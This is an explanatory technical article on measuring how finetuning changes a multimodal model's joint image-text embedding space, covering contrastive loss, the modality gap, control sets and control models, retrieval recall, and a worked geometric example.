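# Comparing a multimodal model's embedding space before and after finetuning

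## What a joint embedding space is and what finetuning changes

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes more than one kind of input, most often images and text. It turns each input into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A joint embedding space contains the points for both images and texts, so one can measure how close a picture is to a sentence. Search, recommendation and image classification all use such spaces. Finetuning means training an existing model (the base model) further on a smaller collection of data, such as pathology slides or patent drawings. This moves the points. Comparing their positions in the base model and the finetuned model is a fairly easy way to find out what the extra training did. Interpreting the comparison is harder, because almost any training moves the points, including training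 that makes the model worse.

### Vectors and similarity

A single coordinate of an embedding seldom means anything by itself. The useful information lies in how vectors stand to one another, and the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their inner product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Many embedding models divide every vector by its own length before output, which puts all the points on a sphere of radius 1. The inner product then equals the cosine, and the squared distance between two points u and v equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so ranking by smallest distance gives the same order as ranking by highest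 cosine.

Rotating the whole embedding space, images and texts together, does not change the cosine similarity between any two inputs. An image can therefore have quite different coordinates after finetuning even though its similarity to every other input is the same.

### How a dual encoder learns its space

The best-known joint embedding space belongs to CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a dual encoder: one network embeds images, another embeds texts, and the two share no weights. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, embeds all the images and all the texts, and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image i and text j. The contrastive loss,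 the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives the matching text for image i, among all the texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the matching image for text i. The loss falls when matching pairs become more similar and when non-matching pairs become less similar.

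The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with one wrong caption. The right caption gets a probability of 51% at τ = 1, 67% at τ = 0.07, and over 99% at τ = 0.01. CLIP's temperature is a trained parameter, which Radford and colleagues started at 0.07 and kept from falling below 0.01. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that it ended up at 0.01. CLIP's training batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions. Even so, at τ = 0.01 the right caption gets a probability of 99% if its similarity is 0.15 higher than that of every wrong caption.

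In such a model, cosine differences of a few hundredths can matter a good deal. A matching pair can also have a cosine well below 1, because adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the loss.

In practice, CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy two separate regions of the shared space. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named this separation the modality gap. Researchers disagree about its cause. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several proposed explanations, including the random starting weights, the contrastive loss, mismatched pairs and too little training.

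Not all later dual encoders use CLIP's loss. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss of its predecessor, which classifies each image-text combination in the batch separately as matching or not. A constant added to all the similarities cancels out in CLIP's loss but not in the sigmoid loss, so it makes little sense to compare the raw cosine levels of a CLIP model with those of a SigLIP model.

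A dual encoder can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a text prompt for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", embeds the prompts and the images, and assigns each image to the category whose prompt is nearest. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object categories. Putting the category names in a sentence template and averaging over 80 different templates raised ImageNet accuracy by almost five percentage points without changing the model.

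Radford and colleagues also found that the method performed poorly on specialised tasks, including classifying satellite images, recognising traffic signs and detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. This weakness is the usual reason for finetuning.

### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model, the kind of system that answers questions about a picture, links an image encoder to a language model through a small network called a connector. The image encoder, often taken from a dual encoder, cuts the image into patches and produces a vector for each. The connector converts these into the format of word vectors, and the language model then processes image and text positions as one sequence, layer after layer, to predict the next piece of text. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) examines a model in which one image takes up 575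 positions.

This design produces a hidden state, the model's intermediate vector, at every position and layer rather than a single vector for the image, so anyone comparing two models has to choose which hidden states to use. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, for instance, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) fix a layer and collect the hidden state that goes with a chosen word in the model's caption, such as "person" or "bus".

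The choice between text and image positions can decide the result. Naghashyar and colleagues took a set of interpretable directions from the original, text-only language model and refitted them to the multimodal version. At text positions, the directions hardly turned in any layer. At image positions, they turned a lot in the early layers and lined up with the originals only in later ones. Measuring only text positions would have suggested that multimodal training changed very little.

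Some recent models combine the two designs. *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a multimodal language model, appends a special token to the input, and uses the final-layer hidden state at that token, scaled to length 1, as the embedding of everything before it. Contrastive training then makes these vectors comparable across inputs. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) describes a similar family of models that put text, images, documents and video into one space. For a before-and-after comparison, such a model behaves much like a dual encoder, except that its input may include a task instruction. The special token comes after the instruction, so the same image can get a different vector under a different instruction.

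### What each kind of finetuning can move

Finetuning procedures differ in which vectors they can change. Identifying those vectors before measuring anything is useful because some results follow from the setup alone.

| Kind of finetuning | What training changes | Image vectors | Text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both encoders | All weights | Move | Move |
| Image encoder only | All weights on the image side | Move | Stay fixed |
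| LoRA | Small matrices added to frozen weights | Move if the image encoder has them | Move if the text encoder has them |
| Adapter on frozen encoders | A few layers after an encoder | Move, as a function of the old vector | The same, if the text side has an adapter |
| Prompt learning | Trainable vectors inside the text prompt | Stay fixed | Move |
| Linear classifier | A classifier on top of the vectors | Stay fixed | Stay fixed |

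If finetuning updates only the image encoder, the text vectors stay fixed, so any change in image-text similarity comes from changes in the image vectors. If it updates both encoders, a matching pair can become more similar because the image vector moved, the text vector moved, or both did.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction beside it. In the notation of Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, the finetuned matrix is

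$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 768 by 768 and r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers in place of 589,824. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. The restriction applies to each weight matrix and not to the embeddings: corrections in many layers, with nonlinear steps between them, can still rearrange the space in complicated ways.

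Shuttleworth and colleagues found that, in text-only language models, LoRA added strong new directions to the weight matrices that resembled none of the old ones, while full training mostly adjusted existing directions. Models trained with LoRA usually lost less of their earlier ability than fully trained ones, though under some settings they lost more.

Adapters are more confined. In Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, the encoders stay frozen and a small two-layer network A transforms the finished image vector f, after which a fixed ratio α blends the old vector with the new:

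$$f^{*}=\alpha A(f)+(1-\alpha)f$$

At α = 0.2, four fifths of the original vector remains. Since the adapter's only input is f, two slides with identical vectors in the base model will still have identical vectors afterwards. An adapter can enlarge existing differences between the encoder's vectors, but it cannot recover details that the encoder discarded.

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) compared several of these methods on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images labelled by land use, with the text encoder frozen. The study is small, with one model family and six passes through the training data, but the differences between methods are large. EuroSAT accuracy is measured with a classifier trained on the image vectors. Retention is the finetuned model's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday images, as a share of the base model's.

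| Method in Xia's EuroSAT runs | Accuracy on EuroSAT | Retention on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last block of the image encoder | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| LoRA | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Full image encoder | 97.2% | 41.2% |

LoRA and full training differ by two percentage points in accuracy and 45 in retention. Xia also averaged the weights of the fully trained encoder with those of the base model, which raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8%, and accuracy on EuroSAT was still 94.5%. Much of what full training changed in the encoder seems to have been of little use for the satellite images.

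The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, can matter more than which weights are trained. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) trained all of CLIP's weights on 1 to 16 examples per category. With Adam, a common optimiser, the first update was 82 to 213 times as large as with plain gradient descent on the three datasets where they measured it. Accuracy fell to an average of 14.5% over six datasets. Shrinking Adam's first update to the size of gradient descent's raised the average to 76.0%.

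### Four senses of domain understanding

"Understanding the domain" is too vague to test. It covers at least four abilities: telling the domain's categories apart, matching its images with the right texts, relating its categories to each other as an expert would, and handling new cases from the domain. A model can gain one of these without the others. The direct evidence for each ability is what the model gets right. The geometry of its vectors is indirect evidence, because performance can vary while the arrangement of the vectors stays the same.

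When a model learns to tell categories apart, images of the same category can move closer together and away from the rest, but they may not need to move at all. In Xia's experiment, a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors before finetuning already reached 85.1% on EuroSAT. Radford and colleagues had also found that a classifier fitted to one labelled example per category beat CLIP's text prompts on this dataset. The base model's vectors separated the land-use types better than classification with text prompts did, so part of the problem was how the model matched images with texts.

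A model whose embedding space looks better can be worse at matching, which depends on whether the right text outranks the wrong ones. Mager and colleagues finetuned CLIP on captioned photographs, once at the usual low temperature and once with a schedule that raised the temperature, τ, to 0.70. With the schedule, the centres of the image and text regions were almost together (0.02 apart, against 0.88 at the low temperature), and a simple classifier could identify the objects in a photograph from the vectors far more precisely. But this model put the right caption first for only 49.7% of images, against 75.8%, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 15.5%, against 51.9%.

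An embedding space may also need to relate categories as experts do. For example, a pathologist would want two subtypes of lung cancer to lie nearer to each other than either does to healthy colon tissue. The contrastive loss has no term for this, since every non-matching text enters the sum in the same way, however close it is to a correct match. Zhou and colleagues added a separate ranking loss to WeMM-Embedding for data with graded relevance labels, reasoning that ordinary contrastive training would ignore the grades. The geometry of the space comes closest to direct evidence of these relations, because one can compare the distances between categories with an expert's judgements. However, experts may group the same diseases by tissue for one purpose and by prognosis for another.

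Finetuned models often do poorly on data unlike what they were finetuned on. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) finetuned only CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose from 68.3% to 81.3%, but average accuracy on five variants of the benchmark, which include sketches and other unfamiliar styles, fell from 58.7% to 54.9%. Their tests in narrower domains use wildlife photographs from cameras absent from the training data and satellite images from other places and times. The finetuned model may sort images from familiar cameras into cleaner groups but place images from a new camera between those groups. A comparison that includes only the familiar cameras would then show only improvement.

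## Choosing the inputs, the layer and the control models

Suppose a hospital has finetuned a dual encoder on captioned pathology slides and wants to know whether the model has learned pathology. A testable version of that claim is that, for slides from hospitals outside the training data, the finetuned model ranks the right diagnosis higher among the candidate captions than the base model does, and that finetuning on unrelated images does not bring the same improvement. It is best to settle the wording of the claim, the measurement that will test it and the result that would count against it before computing any embeddings, because there are dozens of ways to compare two embedding spaces and some of them will look encouraging after almost any finetuning.

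### The comparison set

The comparison set should contain inputs that the finetuning did not use, with labels for whatever the claim is about, such as the diagnosis, and for other things that could produce the same result, such as the hospital and the slide scanner. Image encoders can pick up how an image was captured. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) found that in one CLIP model 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% to 58% in four encoders trained without text. If one scanner produced most of the tumour slides, those slides would lie close together partly because of the scanner.

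In *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019) interviewed 13 people who worked with embeddings. Most compared the neighbours of items they had picked by hand, and many worried that they were missing unexpected changes or that other researchers would suspect cherry-picking. Drawing inputs at random within each label largely avoids both problems. Taking only one item per patient or document also helps, because ten tiles cut from the same slide look alike and make a cluster seem tighter than it is.

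Training items can leak into the comparison set unnoticed. Liu, Deng and Shao (2026), in *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, finetuned CLIP with class descriptions that a language model had written from a few reference images. They checked that none of those images appeared in the test data by comparing image identifiers and file hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. Hashes only match exact copies, so a hash check would miss a slide saved again at another JPEG quality. Splitting the data by patient, or by patent family, before training is safer.

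Computing the same measurement on a sample of training items can reveal memorisation. If matching pairs have become much more similar there than on held-out items, even a small overlap between the two sets would inflate the result. Some measurements are insensitive to this difference, though. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared base and finetuned versions of BERT, an early text-only language model. Their similarity scores hardly changed when they used training items instead of held-out ones, so an unremarkable score of this kind does not rule out leakage.

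### Control sets

Showing that a change is specific to the domain requires control inputs in addition to the comparison set, preferably both a near-domain set and a general one. A near-domain control set shares the domain's format but not its subject. For the pathology model it could hold microscope images of plant tissue, and for a model of patent drawings it could hold line drawings from instruction manuals. A general control set could hold everyday photographs with captions. If the embeddings of the plant tissue images move as much as those of the tumour slides, the model may have adapted to stained tissue under a microscope and learned little about disease.

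The control inputs should resemble the domain inputs in the ways that don't matter to the claim. *ChEmbed* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of how to check this, although its model handles only text. The researchers finetuned an embedding model for searching chemistry papers and compared 800 passages from chemistry preprints with 800 from chemistry-related encyclopedia pages, taking one passage per preprint or page. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart from the base model's embeddings with 95.6% accuracy. Word and character counts alone gave 76.1%, because the preprint passages were longer on average. After the groups were matched by length, the counts gave 47.1%, about chance, while the embeddings still gave 93.6%. Length therefore explained little of the separation, but the study could not determine how much was due to genre, topic or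 formatting.

For images, the equivalent is to match resolution, compression and caption length. Sample size also matters, because some similarity scores come out too high on small samples.

### Embedding everything in the same way

Both models should receive the same files, resized and cropped in the same way, with the same prompt wording. The pooling method (how many vectors are turned into one, for instance by averaging) and the scaling to length 1 must also match. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues used the same passage prefix for all their models, scaled every vector to length 1 and kept the numerical precision the same throughout. A finetuned model sometimes comes with its own preprocessing code, which may resize images differently. Running the base model with both sets of code is a quick way to check. If the two sets of embeddings differ by more than rounding error, part of any before-and-after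 difference comes from the code.

Prompt wording can change the result more than the finetuning does. Liu and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs of diseased crops, with five classes and one labelled training image per class. They finetuned the image encoder with LoRA, using either a short template ("a photo of a" and the class name) or a detailed description of each class. The model finetuned with the short template appears to have gained very different amounts depending on which of their accuracies are compared.

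| Text used for testing | Base CLIP | Finetuned with the short template | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short template | 40.9% | 82.5% | 41.6 points |
| Detailed descriptions | 61.9% | 68.3% | 6.4 points |

The finetuned encoder had adapted to the particular text vectors it trained against. Accuracy rises from 40.9% for the base model tested with the short template to 85.4% for a model finetuned and tested with the detailed descriptions. But the base model reaches 61.9% when tested with the detailed descriptions, so finetuning accounts for only part of the gain. The best way to separate the two effects is to choose a few prompts in advance and run both models on all of them.

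Multimodal language models are at least as sensitive. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained classifiers to recognise dog breeds from the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5, a 32-layer model, as it answered a fixed question about each image. They then replaced the verb "show" in the question with "feature". At layer 13 the classifier's accuracy fell by about 40%, though neither the model nor the classifier had changed. In deeper layers most of the loss disappeared.

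The same prompt can affect the two models differently. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) studies text-only embedding models, including one finetuned on question answering with an instruction attached. It reports that after finetuning, every relevant instruction raised the similarity between question and answer more than before, including instructions absent from the finetuning. Embedding the inputs once without any instruction helps separate a change in how the model represents the input from a change in how strongly it responds to instructions.

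### Choosing the layer and the token

Choosing a layer is usually easy in a dual encoder, because search and classification use the final vector in the joint space. In a multimodal language model, the best layer varies. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) found that the last layer worked best for retrieval with Qwen2-VL-7B and PaliGemma2. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) examined a search method that combines the final embedding with hidden states for individual tokens. The best layer for those hidden states was the last one in jina-embeddings-v4, but layer 28 of 36 in the larger Qwen3-VL-Embedding model and layer 20 of 28 in the smaller one. The best layer can also depend on the kind of concept. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering Gemma 3 towards an emotion worked best in the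 middle layers, while steering it towards an abstract concept worked best near the last layer.

The choice of layer sometimes hardly matters. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports only slight differences between layers of the language model it used to represent texts. However, one cannot know in advance whether this will be true of a new model.

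Finetuning doesn't change all layers equally, so an evaluator looking for a large effect can often find a layer that has one. Merchant and colleagues finetuned the 12-layer BERT on three tasks. Training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another mostly changed the top layers. Training it on reading comprehension changed it from about layer 8 upwards, and training it to analyse grammar had visible effects from layer 4 or 5. A comparison at layer 3 would have suggested that none of the three tasks changed the model much.

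Picking the layer after seeing the results also produces false findings. With 24 layers and a 5% chance of a false positive at each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%, if the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, which lowers the figure, but it can still be far above 5%. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats a model's depth as a source of bias in similarity scores for a similar reason. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found a related problem when comparing language models with vision models. In the BLOOMZ family, the highest score over all layers and the chance level meant to correct it mostly came from different pairs of layers.

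The simplest rule is to use the layer and token that the application uses. If the application doesn't use a particular layer, any rule set in advance will do, such as always taking the middle one. Plotting the other layers is still informative, because an effect that appears in one layer but not in the layers on either side is probably an accident of selection. If the choice of layer has to depend on the data, one can choose it using half of the comparison set and measure the effect on the other half.

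### Control models

Control sets show whether a change is specific to certain inputs. Testing whether the content of the training data caused the change requires finetuning the base model again with some part of the setup altered.

Repeating the finetuning with another random seed shows how much of the result is chance. The seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples and the starting values of newly added weights. A cluster of rare tumours that appears with one seed but not another is weak evidence about the training data. Merchant and colleagues used classifiers to test how much grammatical information BERT kept after finetuning. Most finetuned models lost between half a point and two points, but repeated runs varied by about 0.7 points, so the smaller losses could be noise. Liu and colleagues found a similarly uncertain effect in chest X-rays. With one training image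 per class, detailed descriptions gave an advantage of 0.40 points in the main experiment, but the advantage averaged 0.26 points over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

A control model finetuned on irrelevant data rules out another explanation, that the training method would have produced the change on any data. It should be trained with the same loss, number of steps and learning rate as the real model, but on street photographs, for example, instead of slides. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) uses the same logic for text. When researchers finetune a language model on domain texts to turn it into a sentence-embedding model, it may improve because it has learned to represent whole sentences or because it has learned the domain. Finetuning on one dataset and testing on a different domain separates the two. If the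 budget covers only one control, the model finetuned on irrelevant data is probably the one to choose for a claim about domain knowledge.

Shuffling the captions before finetuning keeps the domain's images and vocabulary but breaks the match between each image and its caption. If a model finetuned on the shuffled data shows the same change as one finetuned on the original pairs, exposure to the images and text was enough to produce that change, without learning which caption belongs to which image.

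The way captions are shuffled affects what a control model can learn. Liu and colleagues gave each class the description of another class, so all images of one crop disease shared the same wrong text. On the crop photographs, the correct descriptions beat the shuffled ones by 53 points before finetuning, but by only 4.6 points after finetuning with five labelled images per class. The model could still learn which images belonged together and attach each group to its wrong description. Clusters could therefore tighten as they would in the real model. Giving every image a caption drawn at random from the whole dataset removes this grouping as well as the correct pairing.

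### Reading the results together

With these pieces in place, the comparison of domain and control inputs has a handful of typical outcomes.

| Domain inputs | Control inputs | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | Hardly moved | The change is specific to the domain, though not necessarily useful |
| Moved | Moved, but less | Partly a general effect of training; only the difference bears on the domain |
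| Moved | Moved as much | A general effect of training, unless the direction of movement says otherwise |
| Hardly moved | Hardly moved | The base model was already adequate, training was too weak, or the change lies in another layer or on the text side |
| Hardly moved | Moved | Possible loss of general ability; also check for mixed-up labels |

If the domain inputs move just as much in an irrelevant-data control model, the first reading fails too, whatever the control inputs do.

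Merchant and colleagues got a result close to the first row. They passed unseen text from the finetuning task and random Wikipedia sentences through BERT and its finetuned versions. They then used RSA to compare the pattern of similarities among 5,000 tokens of each kind before and after finetuning. The patterns changed much more on the task's own text, mainly in the upper layers. The format could have been responsible, because the task inputs came in pairs, such as a question with a passage, while the Wikipedia sentences stood alone. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only the first part of each pair and saw similar trends. However, the reading-comprehension passages also come from Wikipedia, so in that half of the study "domain" refers more to the kind of task than to the subject matter.

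The chemistry model belongs in the second row. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between passages, which fell from 0.570 to 0.030 for the chemistry preprints. It also fell for the encyclopedia passages, which serve as the control set, from 0.517 to 0.163, so the drop for the preprints doesn't by itself show that the model learned to tell chemistry papers apart. The control drop was about two thirds as large, which leaves 0.187 specific to the preprints. The study compared two versions of the chemistry model with the base model. A control model trained the same way on non-chemical text could have shown how much spreading the contrastive loss causes by itself.

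They also counted how many of each passage's nearest neighbours stayed the same. With ten neighbours, the preprints kept 35.4% and the encyclopedia passages 42.7%, which again suggests a larger change in the preprints. With fifty neighbours, the figures were 44.0% and 43.9%. In the other version of the model, which had extra chemical vocabulary, the preprints kept more of their fifty neighbours than the encyclopedia passages did. The neighbour counts are therefore much weaker evidence of a domain-specific change than the average similarities.

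The researchers warn that greater spread does not mean that individual passages became easier to find, and that their analysis cannot show that the geometry caused the retrieval results. The analysis also used only one random sample of passages. The ranking score for retrieving chemistry preprints rose from 0.781 to 0.879, but on a separate set of chemistry tasks, the score for clustering texts by topic fell from 0.607 to 0.508. This difference between retrieval and clustering would be hard to guess from the average cosine.

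Changes in the embeddings of control inputs can reveal information about the finetuning domain. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 language models finetuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They fed unrelated web text to each model before and after finetuning and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the finetuned model's hidden states made it write text resembling the finetuning data. An AI agent given these results identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, even with ten times as many questions.

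The control inputs had moved in a direction that pointed to the domain. Comparing distances between inputs can miss this, because adding the same vector to every point leaves the distances unchanged, so averaging the movement across inputs is also necessary. Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting, because undoing it improved predictions on unrelated text in two of the three models they tested. Vision-language models finetuned on broader domain data showed weaker traces of the same kind.

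## Measuring how similar images and texts are before and after

The simplest before-and-after comparison measures the cosine similarity between each image and its own text. An increase doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at matching them. If a slide's similarity to its caption rises from 0.25 in the base model to 0.60 in the finetuned one, but its similarity to the wrong captions rises just as much, the model is no better at picking the right caption.

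### The similarity matrix

To check this, take N held-out image-text pairs and compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image i with every text j. The result is an N-by-N matrix with the matching pairs on the diagonal. Each model produces one such matrix from the same inputs, and three numbers summarise it:

$$\bar s_{\text{match}}=\frac1N\sum_i s_{ii}\qquad \bar s_{\text{non}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s_{ij}\qquad \text{margin}=\bar s_{\text{match}}-\bar s_{\text{non}}$$

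When the texts are class prompts, an image matches the text of its own class, and the averages run over matching and non-matching combinations. When the texts are captions, two slides may both have the caption "normal colon tissue". Each caption then fits the other slide too, but the formula counts those combinations as non-matching. It is best to leave these combinations out because they make the margin too small.

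The margin cancels any constant that finetuning adds to all the similarities, but not a change in their scale. If finetuning doubles all the differences between cosines, the margin doubles too, even though the ranking of texts for each image stays the same. Training at a higher temperature can have roughly this effect, because it then takes larger cosine differences to produce the same probabilities. Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of the non-matching similarities makes the two models easier to compare.

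Retrieval recall at k avoids the problem of scale, because it depends only on the ranking. It is the share of images whose own text is among the k most similar texts:

$$R@k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{rank}_i\le k]$$

Here $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the right text after sorting all the texts by their similarity to image i. Searching for images with a text uses the columns of the matrix instead of the rows and can give a different result. With one right answer among N candidates, guessing gives a recall at k of k/N, so both models need to be tested on the same candidates. A large k can hide most of the difference between two models. The high-temperature model that Mager and colleagues trained fell 26 percentage points behind the low-temperature one in recall at 1, but only six points behind in recall at 10 (92.8% against 99.2%).

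Resampling the pairs with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and recomputing the change in recall each time gives an uncertainty range. Each resample should use the same pairs for both models. If several slides come from one patient, the resampling should draw patients rather than slides.

### A worked example on a circle

In a two-dimensional embedding space, vectors of length 1 lie on a circle, so a single angle gives each one's position. Suppose there are two images of class A, two of class B, and one text for each class. One finetuned model, Finetune 1, moves the B images and both texts. The other, Finetune 2, moves only the texts.

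| | Base model | Finetune 1 | Finetune 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of class A | 0°, 10° | 0°, 10° | 0°, 10° |
| Images of class B | 20°, 30° | 60°, 70° | 20°, 30° |
| Text for A, text for B | 80°, 90° | 20°, 80° | 30°, 40° |
| Mean matching similarity | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Mean non-matching similarity | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Images nearest to the right text | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

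In the base model, the angles between the images and their own texts are 80°, 70°, 70° and 60°. The cosines are 0.17, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34. The angles to the wrong texts are 90°, 80°, 60° and 50°, and the mean cosine is 0.33. All four images are closer to the text for A, so the model classifies both A images correctly and both B images incorrectly.

The similarity between images and their matching texts nearly triples in both finetuned models, but only Finetune 1 learned to tell the classes apart by their texts. Finetune 2 rotated both texts 50° towards the images, which raised the similarity of matching and non-matching texts alike. In Finetune 2, the text for A is still the nearest text to every image.

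The margin separates the two models well, but it can still mislead. In Finetune 2 it also nearly tripled, from 0.010 to 0.028, although no answers changed. Cosine doesn't fall evenly as the angle grows, so the rotation changed the differences between similarities as well as their level. A small rise in the margin therefore counts as an improvement only if recall also rises.

### Measuring the modality gap

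The modality gap is the distance $\lVert\mu_x-\mu_t\rVert$ between the image centroid $\mu_x$, which is the average of all the image vectors, and the text centroid $\mu_t$, which is the average of all the text vectors. It does not depend on which image is paired with which text. In the circle example, the gap falls from 1.13 in the base model to 0.23 in Finetune 1 and 0.34 in Finetune 2, although only one of the finetuned models improved.

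A little algebra shows why the distance says so little about matching:

$$\lVert\mu_x-\mu_t\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_x\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_t\rVert^2-2\,\mu_x\cdot\mu_t$$

The product $\mu_x\cdot\mu_t$ equals the average similarity over all image-text pairs, matched and mismatched. The other two terms depend on how tightly the images and the texts are packed. So shuffling the captions among the images would not change the distance between the centroids.

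Researchers also define "modality gap" in different ways. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared distance between the centroids, while *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 minus the mean similarity of matching pairs. Values from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same definition.

A relative modality gap takes the spread of the embeddings into account. Let $d_{\text{match}}$ be the mean of 1 − cosine over matching pairs. Let $d_{\text{within}}$ be the mean of 1 − cosine between different images and between different texts, with equal weight for images and texts. Then

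$$\text{relative gap}=\frac{d_{\text{match}}}{d_{\text{match}}+d_{\text{within}}}$$

The relative gap is 0 when every image coincides with its text, and 0.5 when an image is as far from its own text as inputs of the same kind are from each other. For the circle, it is 0.95 for the base model, 0.08 for Finetune 1 and 0.67 for Finetune 2. It stays high in Finetune 2 because the points still occupy a narrow arc. However, a low value doesn't establish that the model separates images by diagnosis, because they can spread out by scanner just as easily.

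Image and text vectors may not be mixed even when their centroids are close. In one of Mager and colleagues' finetuned models, the centroids were only 0.12 apart, but a linear classifier could still tell image vectors from text vectors with 80% accuracy. Training such a classifier is therefore a useful addition to measuring the distance between centroids.

### Where the gap comes from

In 2022, Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the encoders' state before training. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different weights produce different cones. Contrastive training then fails to bring the cones together. According to Mager and colleagues, the 2022 study found that moving the image and text embeddings closer together increased the loss if the temperature was low and the data contained mismatched pairs. The loss did not increase in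 this way when the temperature was higher or the mismatched pairs were removed.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can preserve the separation. The contrastive loss pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from images that give it a high probability. The push is stronger than the pull when the probabilities that all the images in a batch assign to the text add up to more than 1, and weaker when they add up to less. When training starts from two tight clusters far apart, the texts nearest to the images have totals above 1, so training pushes them away from the images while pulling the farthest texts closer. Both clusters become flat along the line between them.

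Once every text has a total of 1, the push and the pull along that line cancel. Training continues to align images with their texts in the other directions, but nothing closes the gap. This theory requires tight, well-separated clusters at the start, which the researchers found in 50 random initialisations of CLIP.

They also considered two rival explanations for the gap. The first is dimensional collapse, meaning that the embeddings vary along only a few dimensions. But in their simulations, a gap remained after training even when the embeddings started with equal variation in every dimension. Schrodi and colleagues proposed the second explanation, information imbalance. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so it can fit many photographs.

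Mager and colleagues found that a gap can form even when the embeddings don't start in separate clusters and the data has no captions. They trained two encoders on altered copies of the same images of handwritten digits and gave both the same starting weights, so there was no gap at the beginning. After training at a temperature of 0.01, the centroids of the two encoders' embeddings were 0.75 apart. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, they were about 0.07 apart.

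One explanation for the modality gap starts from the errors that a model can't avoid. When a wrong text is more similar to an image than the right text is, the loss at a low temperature is roughly the difference between the highest wrong similarity and the right one, divided by the temperature. A difference of 0.05 at a temperature of 0.01 gives a loss of about 5. The model can reduce this loss by moving all the similarities closer to their average, without changing their order. If an image has nearly the same similarity to every text, the texts form a tight cluster far away from it, which is the modality gap.

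Chowers and colleagues describe one set of conditions that preserves a gap, but the digit experiment shows that those conditions aren't necessary. The gap may well have several causes. The temperature and the loss can change it whatever the training data contain, so a control model finetuned on irrelevant data is especially useful in a before-and-after comparison.

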